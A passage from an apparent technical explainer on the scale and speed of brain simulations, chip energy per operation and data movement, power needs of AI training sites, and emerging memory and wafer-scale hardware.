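| NEST GPU, projected for JUPITER | 100 trillion | 23 bytes | not calculated |

The full CerebroSim model needs at least 4,608 nodes, so it can't use more than about 26.5 bytes per synapse. That would still be a lot for a program that doesn't store its synapses. The index, message buffers and neurons probably take up most of the memory.

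A plain list of synapses at 8 bytes each would occupy 0.8 petabytes (PB; 1 PB is 1,000 TB), about two-thirds of the HBM on 18,432 nodes. To run in real time at three spikes per neuron per second, the machine would have to read 2.4 PB of synapse records every second, which is under 2% of the roughly 147 PB its HBM can deliver. Even if the processor had to fetch 64 bytes for each 8-byte record, the traffic would use only 13% of the bandwidth. Waiting for each scattered read would slow the simulation more than limited bandwidth would. CerebroSim shortens the wait by requesting the next synapse while it processes the current one.

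### How fast the full model runs

The largest test took about 49 minutes of computing. The paper doesn't state how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so its speed relative to real time is unknown.

The message sizes allow a rough estimate of the minimum real-time factor. If each process receives 357 bytes from 19,000 others in every step, a node with 16 processes receives about 108 MB. LineShine's network can deliver about 190 GB per second to a node, so receiving the data takes over half a millisecond. If each step simulates a tenth of a millisecond, the real-time factor would be at least 5. Assuming one message per step fits the data, because 357 bytes can hold about 89 spikes at 4 bytes each, or three spikes per neuron per second. The true minimum could be lower if processes on the same node share what they receive.

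The simulation scales well with extra nodes. Quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the full model about 3.8 times as fast. A model half the size gained less from doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432, because each node had too little computing left to keep it busy while data moved between nodes.

### Other large simulations

Researchers ran models with this many synapses long ago. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses on 27 processors. He couldn't store the connections either, so his program regenerated them at each step, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, about 1,500 times slower than real time. IBM's simulation modelled the circuits of a planned chip, with synapses that were either on or off. The number of synapses is therefore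 a poor measure of how closely a simulation resembles a brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | simple spiking neurons, regenerated synapses | 27 processors | real-time factor 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | very simple neurons, on/off synapses | Sequoia supercomputer | real-time factor 1,542 |
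| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | simple neurons, no individually stored synapses | 14,012 GPUs | — |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | detailed electrical model of each cell | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 7.31 petaFLOP/s (estimate) |
| NEST GPU, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | simple neurons, stored synapses | 1,024 GPUs | — |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | simple neurons, random synapses | 18,432 LineShine nodes | 24.44 petaFLOP/s |

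Two years before CerebroSim, a Chinese project called the Digital Brain simulated the same number of neurons with about half the synapses. It reduces traffic by placing neurons that communicate heavily with each other on the same GPU and by routing messages between groups of GPUs.

The mouse simulation ran on Fugaku, Japan's largest supercomputer. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with 86 connected regions. Its neurons are biophysical, meaning that the program calculates each cell's electrical behaviour. Such models usually divide a cell into many short sections, each with its own voltage and channels for charged particles. Each Fugaku node handled about 62 neurons, while each LineShine node handled 4.7 million. A LineShine node is a few dozen times as fast, but this explains only a small part of the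 difference. The team may also have used more nodes than the model needed to finish sooner.

NEST GPU is the graphics-processor version of NEST, a simulator long used by neuroscientists. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues tested it on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025). Each GPU stored 225,000 neurons with 11,250 incoming connections each, for a total of 2.53 billion synapses. Leonardo's operators didn't allow runs on more than 1,024 GPUs, so the team estimated the memory and time needed for larger networks by having four processes build their share of one as if all the others existed. By this estimate, all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, about a tenth of their figure for the human cortex.

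The team projects that JUPITER, at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. This is mainly a prediction about memory, because building part of a network shows whether the data fit but not how fast thousands of nodes can exchange spikes.

Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes the human-scale run as still in preparation. It also says the team had demonstrated that such a network could run on JUPITER, but the 2025 paper contains only the projection. The article predates June 2026, because it ranks JUPITER fourth in the world and LineShine's arrival that month moved JUPITER to fifth. There seems to be no published result from a completed run as of early October 2026.

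### Why small models run faster

The best speed measurements come from a much smaller model of the circuit under one square millimetre of cortex, with on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) collects results for this model from many research groups. In 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. By 2018 it took 2.5 seconds on 12 ordinary server nodes, and by 2023 it took 0.27 seconds on a single graphics card. A cluster of reprogrammable chips built for brain simulation took 0.05 seconds.

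Larger models have been slower, even on more hardware. Golosio and colleagues also simulated 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 GPUs. Each second of simulated activity took an average of 15 seconds to compute.

Adding machines can slow a simulation down. In *OACM*, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 1.5 seconds of activity in a marmoset brain model with 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses. The ordinary version of the NEST simulator took 72 seconds on 58 nodes and 295 seconds on 174. In another simulator, CORTEX, communication and waiting took over 70% of the running time on 174 nodes.

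Their own method, OACM, makes the processes wait for each other only every 20 steps. In between, each process carries on with the spikes that have arrived so far. If a spike arrives late, the process restores the affected neuron's earlier state and recalculates its activity. If the recalculation shows that the neuron shouldn't have fired, the process sends an "anti-spike" that subtracts the mistaken input from the neuron's targets. With this method, the marmoset model took 13 seconds on 174 nodes, a real-time factor of 8.7. On 58 nodes it took 18 seconds, so tripling the number of nodes made it only 1.4 times as fast.

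Latency also limits the speedup from faster hardware. To run 100 times faster than real time, a simulator must finish each step in a microsecond. A single message takes about half a microsecond over a modern InfiniBand connection and five microseconds over an older one. GPU software adds a further fixed delay. GeNN, a simulator for single GPUs, launches four separate programs in each step, and each launch takes at least about 2.5 microseconds. The launches alone limit the cortical model to about ten times real-time speed.

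### What the models leave out

None of the human-scale models contains the measured wiring of a human brain. Scans give the approximate strength of connections between regions, but they don't show which neuron connects to which. The largest complete wiring map that Tangermann mentions is of a fruit fly's brain. It has 54.5 million synapses, and CerebroSim has nearly two million times as many.

Measured wiring would take more memory because the program could no longer regenerate it from a seed. It would have to store each synapse's target, strength and delay, which in CerebroSim would take about 6 bytes per synapse if tightly packed. But measured wiring could reduce communication. Golosio and colleagues point out that many connections in the cortex extend only a few hundred micrometres and that only a limited fraction of neurons reach distant areas. A simulator could put neighbouring neurons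 on the same node and send far fewer messages between nodes, an advantage that random networks like the one they tested don't offer.

CerebroSim's synapses also never change, so the model can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists don't yet know enough about its rules across the whole brain. Adding it would also be technically demanding. Each synapse would have its own history, so the program would have to store its current strength and update it after each change. Many learning rules also depend on how recently the neurons on both sides fired. If this took 4 more bytes, an 8-byte record would grow to 12, and the records for all the synapses would take 1.2 PB, slightly more than the HBM of the 18,432 nodes in the run. If the model could also grow new connections, the processes would have to keep updating their lists of where to send spikes.

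Learning also requires much longer simulations, since it takes minutes or hours in a living brain. An hour of activity takes 15 hours to simulate at a real-time factor of 15, and would take 64 days at IBM's 2012 speed. Senk and colleagues write that even with the best simulators, researchers still can't study learning in models much larger than the one-square-millimetre circuit.

Simulating cell chemistry could take even more resources, depending on how much of it matters. If each synapse needed ten chemical quantities of 4 bytes each, they would take up 4 PB in total, which fits in LineShine's memory but not in its HBM. Reading and updating all of them once would take 18,432 nodes at least 54 milliseconds, even if all their memory were as fast as HBM. Updating them in every step would therefore make the real-time factor over 500. But many chemical processes are slow, and updating them every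 10 milliseconds would reduce the factor to about 5. Some neurons are also in direct electrical contact. To simulate this, the simulation's processes would have to exchange voltages in every step, whether or not a neuron fired.

Researchers have little evidence that the largest models behave like real brains. Feng and colleagues show the activity of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that processes touch, in a normal and an epileptic version of the model. The two patterns look different in plausible ways, but the team acknowledges a mismatch between the output of such simulations and brain scans.

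Tests of overall activity can also miss important errors, such as the wrong strengths for individual synapses. In the one-square-millimetre model, researchers replaced the varied synapse strengths with a single average for each group of neurons, and the usual measures of correlated activity didn't change. More sensitive tests need longer runs, and recording the spikes slows them down. Turning recording off made NEST GPU's simulations about 20% faster on average.

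Scientists still have reasons to build models at full size. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't. Shrinking a network also forces the modeller to change the number or strength of its connections, which can alter its activity. But Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who develops such simulators, told New Scientist that building a simulation as large as a brain is not the same as simulating the brain, Tangermann reports.

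Testing the model's behaviour would require giving it senses and a way to act. The simulator could slow a virtual world down to match the brain's speed. But a model that controls a robot would need a real-time factor of 1 or less. According to the estimate above, CerebroSim could not achieve this on LineShine unless its processes share much of the data they receive.

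## Energy per operation and power per site

Every operation a chip performs and every bit it moves turns electricity into heat. Cooling limits how much heat a chip can shed, and the power supply limits how much a whole site can draw. In lecture slides, Froening (2026) gives the resulting limit on speed as

operations per second = watts ÷ (joules per operation + joules spent moving its data)

Moving data uses energy even when it overlaps with arithmetic and adds nothing to the running time. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes runs on NVIDIA's A100 that took nearly the same time but whose energy use per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6.

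### Arithmetic and data movement

Engineers measure these energies in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Karfakis and colleagues built a program that predicts a language-model job's energy use by adding up the energy each component uses. The table converts their A100 figures, which come from published measurements, to the energy needed to handle one 16-bit number.

| A100 | Energy | Relative to one FLOP |
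|---|---|---|
| One FLOP in a matrix unit | 0.70 pJ | 1 |
| One FLOP in a general-purpose (vector) unit | 13 pJ | 19 |
| Fetching a number from a multiprocessor's shared memory | 25 pJ | 36 |
| Fetching a number from the shared cache | 75 pJ | 108 |
| Fetching a number from HBM | 210 pJ | 300 |
| Sending a number to another GPU | 128 pJ | 183 |

With these energy figures, the program's predictions were off by 3 to 7% on average in tests on up to eight A100s, so the figures are probably about right in combination. For the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ per FLOP and 11.68 pJ per bit of HBM traffic. Fetching a 16-bit number from HBM then takes as much energy as 360 FLOP, so the energy needed for arithmetic has fallen faster than the energy needed for memory access.

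The last row of the table covers only the link. If the number starts in the other GPU's HBM, reading it there brings the total to about 340 pJ. Traffic to another machine also passes through network adapters and switches, which use more energy. In a design that puts memory behind a switch, Karfakis and colleagues allow 10.5 pJ per bit for the link and switch, compared with 8 pJ per bit for a direct link between GPUs.

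The multiplier and adder use only part of the 0.70 pJ. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists 0.21 pJ for a 16-bit multiplication and 0.11 pJ for an addition in a 7-nanometre process, the same generation as the A100's, which averages 0.16 pJ per operation. The rest presumably goes to wires, registers and control circuits, and to adding up results at higher precision.

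Published energy figures for HBM vary because they cover different parts of a bit's path. *RPU* (2026) gives 3.44 pJ per bit for the recent HBM3e, and Lemieux and Overton's table gives about 5.5 pJ per bit for the older HBM2. The A100's total is 13.1 pJ per bit, of which 4.6 is used in the memory itself and 8.5 in carrying the bit through the GPU.

The comparison with on-chip memory also depends on what it includes. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), fetching a byte from DRAM takes roughly 100 times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip memory. Lemieux and Overton's figures give a ratio of 47 between HBM2 and a very small (8 KB) on-chip memory. On the A100, fetching data from HBM takes only eight times as much energy as fetching it from shared memory and three times as much as from the shared cache, because data also travel some distance inside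 a large chip.

### What batching does to energy

On an H100, reading the 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of 16-bit numbers from the earlier example out of HBM takes 18.7 millijoules, while the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.1 millijoules. For a batch of 1,000 tokens, memory traffic uses 22 millijoules and arithmetic uses 104, so each token needs about 150 times less energy than it would alone. These figures leave out idle power and traffic within the chip.

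Arithmetic and memory access use equal energy at 180 FLOP per byte. Below that, memory access uses most of the energy, but in the batch of 1,000, arithmetic uses over 80% of the energy counted. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that arithmetic units use only a tiny fraction of a chip's energy, which fits operations below 180 FLOP per byte but not the large matrix multiplications in training.

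Generating text for a single user is the least energy-efficient case. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format needs 2.24 joules per token just to read its parameters from LPDDR5, a low-power memory that uses about 20 pJ per bit. At ten tokens per second, that is 22 watts. A trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter would need 187 joules per token at the H100's energy per bit.

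Very small batches waste arithmetic too. Matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, so the software fills the unused rows with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 generating text with an 8-billion-parameter model could perform up to 64 times as many operations as the job required. The padding used up to a fifth of the energy, not counting idle power.

Better hardware saves little energy if the developer keeps running the job the same way. In simulations, Karfakis and colleagues doubled the A100's memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed, and none of these changes cut energy use by more than 6%. The savings grew when they also changed the batch sizes and how the work was divided. Doubling memory capacity then cut the energy of training a 70-billion-parameter model by 28%, mainly because the GPUs no longer had to recompute activations and could split their matrices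 into fewer pieces.

### The power cost of full memory bandwidth

The power that memory traffic needs is

watts = bytes per second × 8 × joules per bit

| Chip | HBM bandwidth | Energy per bit | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.04 TB/s | 13.1 pJ | 214 W |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 11.68 pJ | 313 W |
| Rubin, memory only, at the HBM3e figure | 19.2 TB/s | 3.44 pJ | 528 W |
| Rubin, whole path, at the H100 figure | 19.2 TB/s | 11.68 pJ | 1,794 W |

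Using an H100's full memory bandwidth would take 45% of its 700-watt limit. The Rubin rows are estimates, because they use the energy per bit of older hardware. But Rubin moves 5.7 times as many bytes per second as the H100, so its memory traffic takes more power unless the energy per bit has fallen by at least the same factor.

The links between GPUs need less power because they carry less data. A Rubin GPU that sends 1.5 TB/s to its neighbours at 8 pJ per bit would use 96 watts.

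### The physical floors

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, you can't tell from the output which inputs were 0. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way around the limit is reversible computing, in which the inputs can always be recovered from the outputs.

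The H100's 0.52 pJ per FLOP is about 180 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, but much of that gap can't be closed. A FLOP involves many switching transistors, and a transistor operating at the limit would make constant errors because of random thermal motion. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a reliable switch needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They also estimate that even a very lean chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current processors.

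Wires set a second lower limit on the energy per operation. Charging a wire of capacitance C (the charge it stores per volt) to voltage V and then discharging it turns CV² joules into heat. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so at 0.7 volts each millimetre uses about 0.1 pJ. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to carry a bit across a whole chip at 0.6 pJ. A 16-bit number therefore takes about 10 pJ, as much energy as an H100 uses for 18 FLOP.

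The capacitance of a given length of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Narrower wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most. Designers can also shorten the wires or lower the voltage, and halving the voltage cuts the energy needed to send a signal by three quarters.

Leakage limits how far the voltage can fall. Transistors let a little current through even when they are off. At a lower voltage they switch more slowly, so each operation takes longer and more current leaks before it finishes. Ho and colleagues cite studies finding that some circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, and another arguing that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

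Ho and colleagues treat leakage as negligible in their estimate, provided the voltage stays high enough, because newer transistors, in which the control electrode wraps around a raised fin of silicon, can leak tens of thousands of times less than older ones. Leakage looked like a much bigger problem with the older designs. At the 10 nanoamperes per transistor reported for them, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would lose 520 watts to leakage while idle.

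### How much efficiency conventional chips can still gain

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the plausible range for each quantity and calculated the best achievable efficiency. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule. The H100 peaks at about 1.4 × 10¹², so by their central estimate efficiency could improve 207-fold.

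The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation), a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. It also depends on the rule for converting between formats. Rubin runs 4-bit training only 8.75 times as fast as 16-bit, and using that ratio instead of 16 would raise the remaining gain to about 380-fold.

Ho and colleagues note that the efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, compared with every 1.5 years for computers in general between 1946 and 2000. At the GPU rate, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would come about 21 years after it, in the early 2040s.

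The calculation covers digital chips that lose the energy of every switch as heat and keep memory separate from logic. It excludes optical links, computing inside memory and reversible circuits. Because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, it is optimistic for jobs that depend on memory.

Suppose the H100's arithmetic became 207 times as efficient while its HBM traffic still used 11.68 pJ per bit. Energy use would fall by a factor of only 2.6 for a job with 295 FLOP per byte, the chip's balance point for 16-bit numbers, and by a factor of 45 for one with 10,000 FLOP per byte. It would barely fall for a single user's conversation, which has about one FLOP per byte.

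### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. CerebroSim, the human-scale simulation described above, ran on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. According to the TOP500 ranking, the whole machine draws 42.2 megawatts (MW) on the standard ranking test. If power is proportional to the number of nodes, CerebroSim's nodes would draw about 34 MW, or 1.7 million times as much as a brain. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reports 690 watts per processor, so the processors alone would account for 25 MW of this.

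At 34 MW, the 49-minute run used about 28 megawatt-hours, enough to power a brain for 160 years. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because processors waiting for memory usually draw less power than they do in the ranking test. CerebroSim performed about 0.7 billion FLOP per joule, compared with 52 billion in that test.

Reading synapses needs only a small part of this power. A real-time simulation would have to read 2.4 PB per second, which takes 66 kilowatts if the energy per bit covers only the memory and 224 kilowatts if it covers the whole path to the processor. This is thousands of times the brain's power, but at least 150 times less than CerebroSim's nodes draw. Simulations could therefore become much more energy-efficient before the energy of HBM becomes the limit.

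The brain has about 100 trillion connections and runs on 20 watts, so physics allows a network of that size to use that little power. Silicon chips may not be able to do the same, since brains use slow chemical signals and store each connection's strength where the signal arrives.

The ratio of 1.7 million also compares two different jobs. CerebroSim doesn't learn or produce behaviour, but it does a lot of calculation that a brain doesn't, because it solves equations for every neuron in every time step. A program that performed a brain's useful tasks wouldn't necessarily have to imitate its cells, and might need far less power than the simulation.

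Energy per operation is no better as a common measure, because the brain's apparent efficiency changes by a factor of more than 3,000 depending on how an operation is defined. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, which gives 0.02 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). If an operation is instead one spike arriving at one synapse, and each neuron fires three times per second, the brain performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 67 femtojoules each.

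### The power of a training run

For a training run, the power of the chips is

watts = FLOP ÷ (seconds × utilization × peak FLOP per joule)

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP over three months (7.9 million seconds) at 40% utilization would need 3.2 million H100s. At 700 watts each, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, the GPUs would draw 2.2 gigawatts (GW), excluding the rest of their servers.

The same run in 16-bit numbers would take about 790,000 Rubin GPUs. If each draws 3 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's other processors and switches, the computing equipment needs 2.4 GW. A half-kilowatt change in the draw per GPU would change the total by 0.4 GW.

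Cooling and power conversion require additional power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies the power of the computing equipment by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The site would therefore need between 2.8 and 3.3 GW.

| 10²⁸ FLOP in three months on Rubin GPUs | GPUs | Computing equipment | Whole site, at 1.2 |
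|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilization | 790,000 | 2.4 GW | 2.8 GW |
| 8-bit, 20% utilization | 360,000 | 1.1 GW | 1.3 GW |
| 8-bit, 40% utilization | 180,000 | 0.54 GW | 0.65 GW |

These figures are based on the chips drawing full power throughout, which probably overstates their average draw, but the site must still be able to supply the peaks.

The 16-bit run would use about 6.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry paid in 2023, this would cost $620 million.

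### The largest sites

In November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, the three largest AI data centres could supply their computing equipment with the following power:

- New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic: 1,037 MW
- Colossus 2: 946 MW
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene: 824 MW

The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite images of cooling equipment and expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order of the three is uncertain.

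If New Carlisle's whole capacity went to Rubin GPUs, they could complete about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months with 16-bit numbers, less than half of the example's 10²⁸. With 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization, they could complete nearly 2 × 10²⁸. Power therefore doesn't rule out a 10²⁸ FLOP run at a single site today, but the site would need the newest chips and low-precision training. A developer could also spread the run over several sites.

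Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, and New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW that year. Quartz (2026) reports that Stargate as a whole has about 7 GW of planned capacity, a target of 10 GW, and over $400 billion in investment. If the money covers the planned 7 GW, each gigawatt costs about $57 billion, which is much more than the electricity bill for a single run.

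The planned sites imply that the computing capacity of the largest site will grow more slowly than it has recently. Epoch AI finds that this capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in the 18 months to mid-2028, but the power of the largest site on Epoch AI's list only doubles in that time. Computing per watt would have to rise 2.7-fold to sustain the rate, and if it doubles every 2.7 years, it will rise only 1.5-fold. The list includes only projects already under construction, so a larger site could still appear.

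### Grid connections and power on site

A site that needs a gigawatt can wait years for its grid connection, because the utility may first have to build new lines, substations or power plants. If the size of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a one-year delay will cut a new site's size relative to the largest by more than two-thirds.

Developers can start sooner by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. Chips cost so much more than electricity that this is attractive even when the power is expensive. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Leaving it idle for one of those years wastes $6,000 of its purchase price. To avoid that delay, a developer could pay three times the normal price for electricity for all five years and still break even. But turbines need their own gas supplies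 and permits, so they can shorten the wait without removing it.

### Projections, and where power sets the limit

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Lemieux and Overton report that the agency's April 2025 projections for 2035 go as high as 1,750 TWh, an average of 200 GW. They note that construction for AI has since exceeded all expectations.

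Given the limits on data movement, current racks should be able to train efficiently up to somewhere between 10²⁹ and 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A three-month run using 16-bit numbers would need 24 GW of computing equipment at the lower end, about half the average power of all data centres in 2024. At the upper end it would need about 710 GW, or over a fifth of the world's electricity. A run at the latency limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would take more electricity than the world generates.

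Eight-bit arithmetic at the same utilization would cut these figures by a factor of 4.4, and more efficient chips would cut them further. If conventional chips reached the maximum efficiency in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, one gigawatt could power about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three months at 40% utilization. Until chips come much closer to that efficiency, a developer will run short of power before reaching the latency limit.

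## Hardware designs that could relax the limits

The limits described so far apply to processors that keep most of their data in HBM and exchange it over electrical links. Companies and researchers are working on other designs, some of which are on sale and others that exist only as calculations. Most of these designs speed up the reading of parameters, so they help more with generating text from finished models than with training new ones.

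### Newer HBM, and flash beside it

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data wires times the data rate of each. JEDEC (2025), the body that sets memory standards, specified 2,048 wires per stack for HBM4, twice as many as in the previous generation. At 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per wire, this gives 2 TB/s per stack.

Memory makers have exceeded the standard. Micron claims over 2.8 TB/s for each stack it now produces in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin*. TechRadar's *Samsung says it “took the leap” with HBM4* reports that Samsung claims 3.3 TB/s, which requires 13 Gb/s per wire. At 11.7 Gb/s, which Samsung calls its consistent speed, a stack would reach 3.0 TB/s. Memory makers are competing on speed partly because NVIDIA raised its target for Rubin from 13 to 22 TB/s per GPU, according to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth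 memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026). But Rubin's specification lists 19.2 TB/s, or 2.4 TB/s from each of its eight stacks.

In June 2026 SK Hynix previewed the next version, HBM4E, with 48 GB and 4 TB/s per stack (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*). Eight such stacks would have 1.7 times Rubin's bandwidth. For a model that fills the memory, the ceiling for one user would rise less, from 67 to 83 tokens per second, because there would also be more memory to read.

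Heat is a growing obstacle. Micron reports that its new memory stacks have 2.3 times the bandwidth of its previous ones and 20% better power efficiency. Samsung reports 2.7 times the bandwidth and 40% better efficiency. If efficiency means bytes moved per joule, each company's new stacks use about 1.9 times as much power at full speed as its previous ones.

Stack height is another limit. JEDEC caps it at 775 micrometres, the thickness of the processor beside the stack, because the same cooling plate has to touch both. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* describes how SK Hynix fits 16 layers under this limit by thinning each chip to about 50 micrometres and halving the gaps between chips. Customers are testing these stacks, while the 12-layer version is in mass production. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper to copper without solder, would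 close the gaps, but SK Hynix doesn't expect to use it before HBM5.

HBM has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, calculate that its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025. For DDR4, an older standard memory, both prices fell by about half between 2022 and 2025.

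Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, suggest adding high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. SanDisk proposed the idea, and SK Hynix has joined its development. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, one stack would hold 512 GB and deliver 1.6 TB/s, about ten times the capacity of an HBM4 stack at the same bandwidth and up to twice the power. Eight stacks could hold a model the size of Kimi K3 in 8-bit format next to a single processor.

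Reading all eight stacks would take 0.3 seconds, so flash suits models that use a small share of their parameters for each token. Flash also wears out after a limited number of writes, and each read has a delay of microseconds. A trained model's parameters can stay in flash, but the key-value cache and the values that constantly change during training need ordinary memory.

### Memory stacked on the processor

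HBM connects only along the edges of a processor. Stacking DRAM directly on top lets the connections cover the whole surface, so data travel a much shorter distance. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives a density of 110,000 connections per square millimetre and an energy of 0.66 to 0.88 pJ per bit, 77 to 83% less than HBM uses. At Rubin's bandwidth, memory traffic would then use 101 to 135 watts instead of the 528 estimated above for the memory alone.

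A simpler version puts arithmetic circuits into the base layer of an ordinary HBM stack. Ma and Patterson expect this to cut the power used for memory access by a factor of two to three without changing the bandwidth.

In the simulations of *DeepStack* (2026), stacking more than about nine layers of DRAM reduced the bandwidth that the processor could use, although the theoretical bandwidth kept rising. To use the full bandwidth, a chip must keep sending requests while it waits for earlier ones to be filled. At 20 TB/s and a delay of 500 nanoseconds, it must have 10 MB of data requested but not yet received at any moment, and the simulated chip's buffers were too small for that. Each connected layer also needs control circuits, which leave less space for arithmetic units.

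The most serious problem is heat, because the processor and the memory warm each other and share one cooling surface. *DeepStack* found the fewest overheating cases when the chip read prompts or generated text for small batches, so large batches are the hardest to cool, though they are the most economical way to serve users. *Tasa* (2025) proposes combining fast cores for multiplying matrices by matrices with energy-efficient ones for multiplying matrices by vectors. Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic at a low clock speed and voltage, which barely slows text generation but would slow training.

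These results for language models come from simulations. Cerebras, an American chip company, plans to stack DRAM on a processor two product generations from now.

### Wafer-scale chips

Chipmakers normally cut a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, into dozens of processors. Cerebras turns nearly the whole wafer into one chip with hundreds of thousands of small cores, each next to its own SRAM. The company's current chip, the WSE-3T, has 44 GB of SRAM with a combined bandwidth of 43.2 PB/s, according to Cerebras (2026). The chip has 2,250 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU but 15% of its memory capacity.

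*WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an older Cerebras chip, the WSE-2, with NVIDIA's A100, which is from the same manufacturing generation. Both chips ran Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in 16-bit format.

| Job | Speed of WSE-2 relative to A100 | Work per joule relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix times a vector | 606× | 22× |
| Large matrix times a matrix | 8.3× | 0.31× |
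| Generating text with Llama 3 8B | 32× (2,480 against 78 tokens per second) | 1.4× |

The wafer has about 56 times the area of an A100, so it generated fewer tokens per square millimetre. For matrix-by-matrix products, which account for most of the arithmetic in training, it used more than three times as much energy. He et al. expect the gap to shrink because the WSE-3 doubled the efficiency of each core.

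Memory bandwidth did not limit the WSE-2's speed. At 22 PB/s, the chip could read the model's 16 GB more than a million times per second, but it generated only 2,480 tokens per second. An A100 can read the model 127 times per second, so its 78 tokens per second were 61% of the maximum its memory bandwidth allows.

Much of the wafer's loss came from idle time. Each core has only 48 KB of memory, so the team had to arrange the layers in a pipeline, and waiting in this pipeline cut utilization fivefold. Messages also take time to cross the wafer, because they may pass through hundreds of cores. When the team enlarged the grid from 420 × 420 to 660 × 660 cores, generation slowed from 2,700 to 2,243 tokens per second.

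Cerebras reports that its new system, the CS-4, generates 4,400 tokens per second for each user of gpt-oss-120B, up to 30 times the speed of GPU systems. The CS-4 contains three wafers, and the company says a message between wafers takes as little as two microseconds, down from five.

Wafer-scale chips are in commercial use, running the "Ultrafast" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras lays out the future of wafer-scale AI*. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 MW of wafer-scale computing capacity through 2028 for more than $10 billion.

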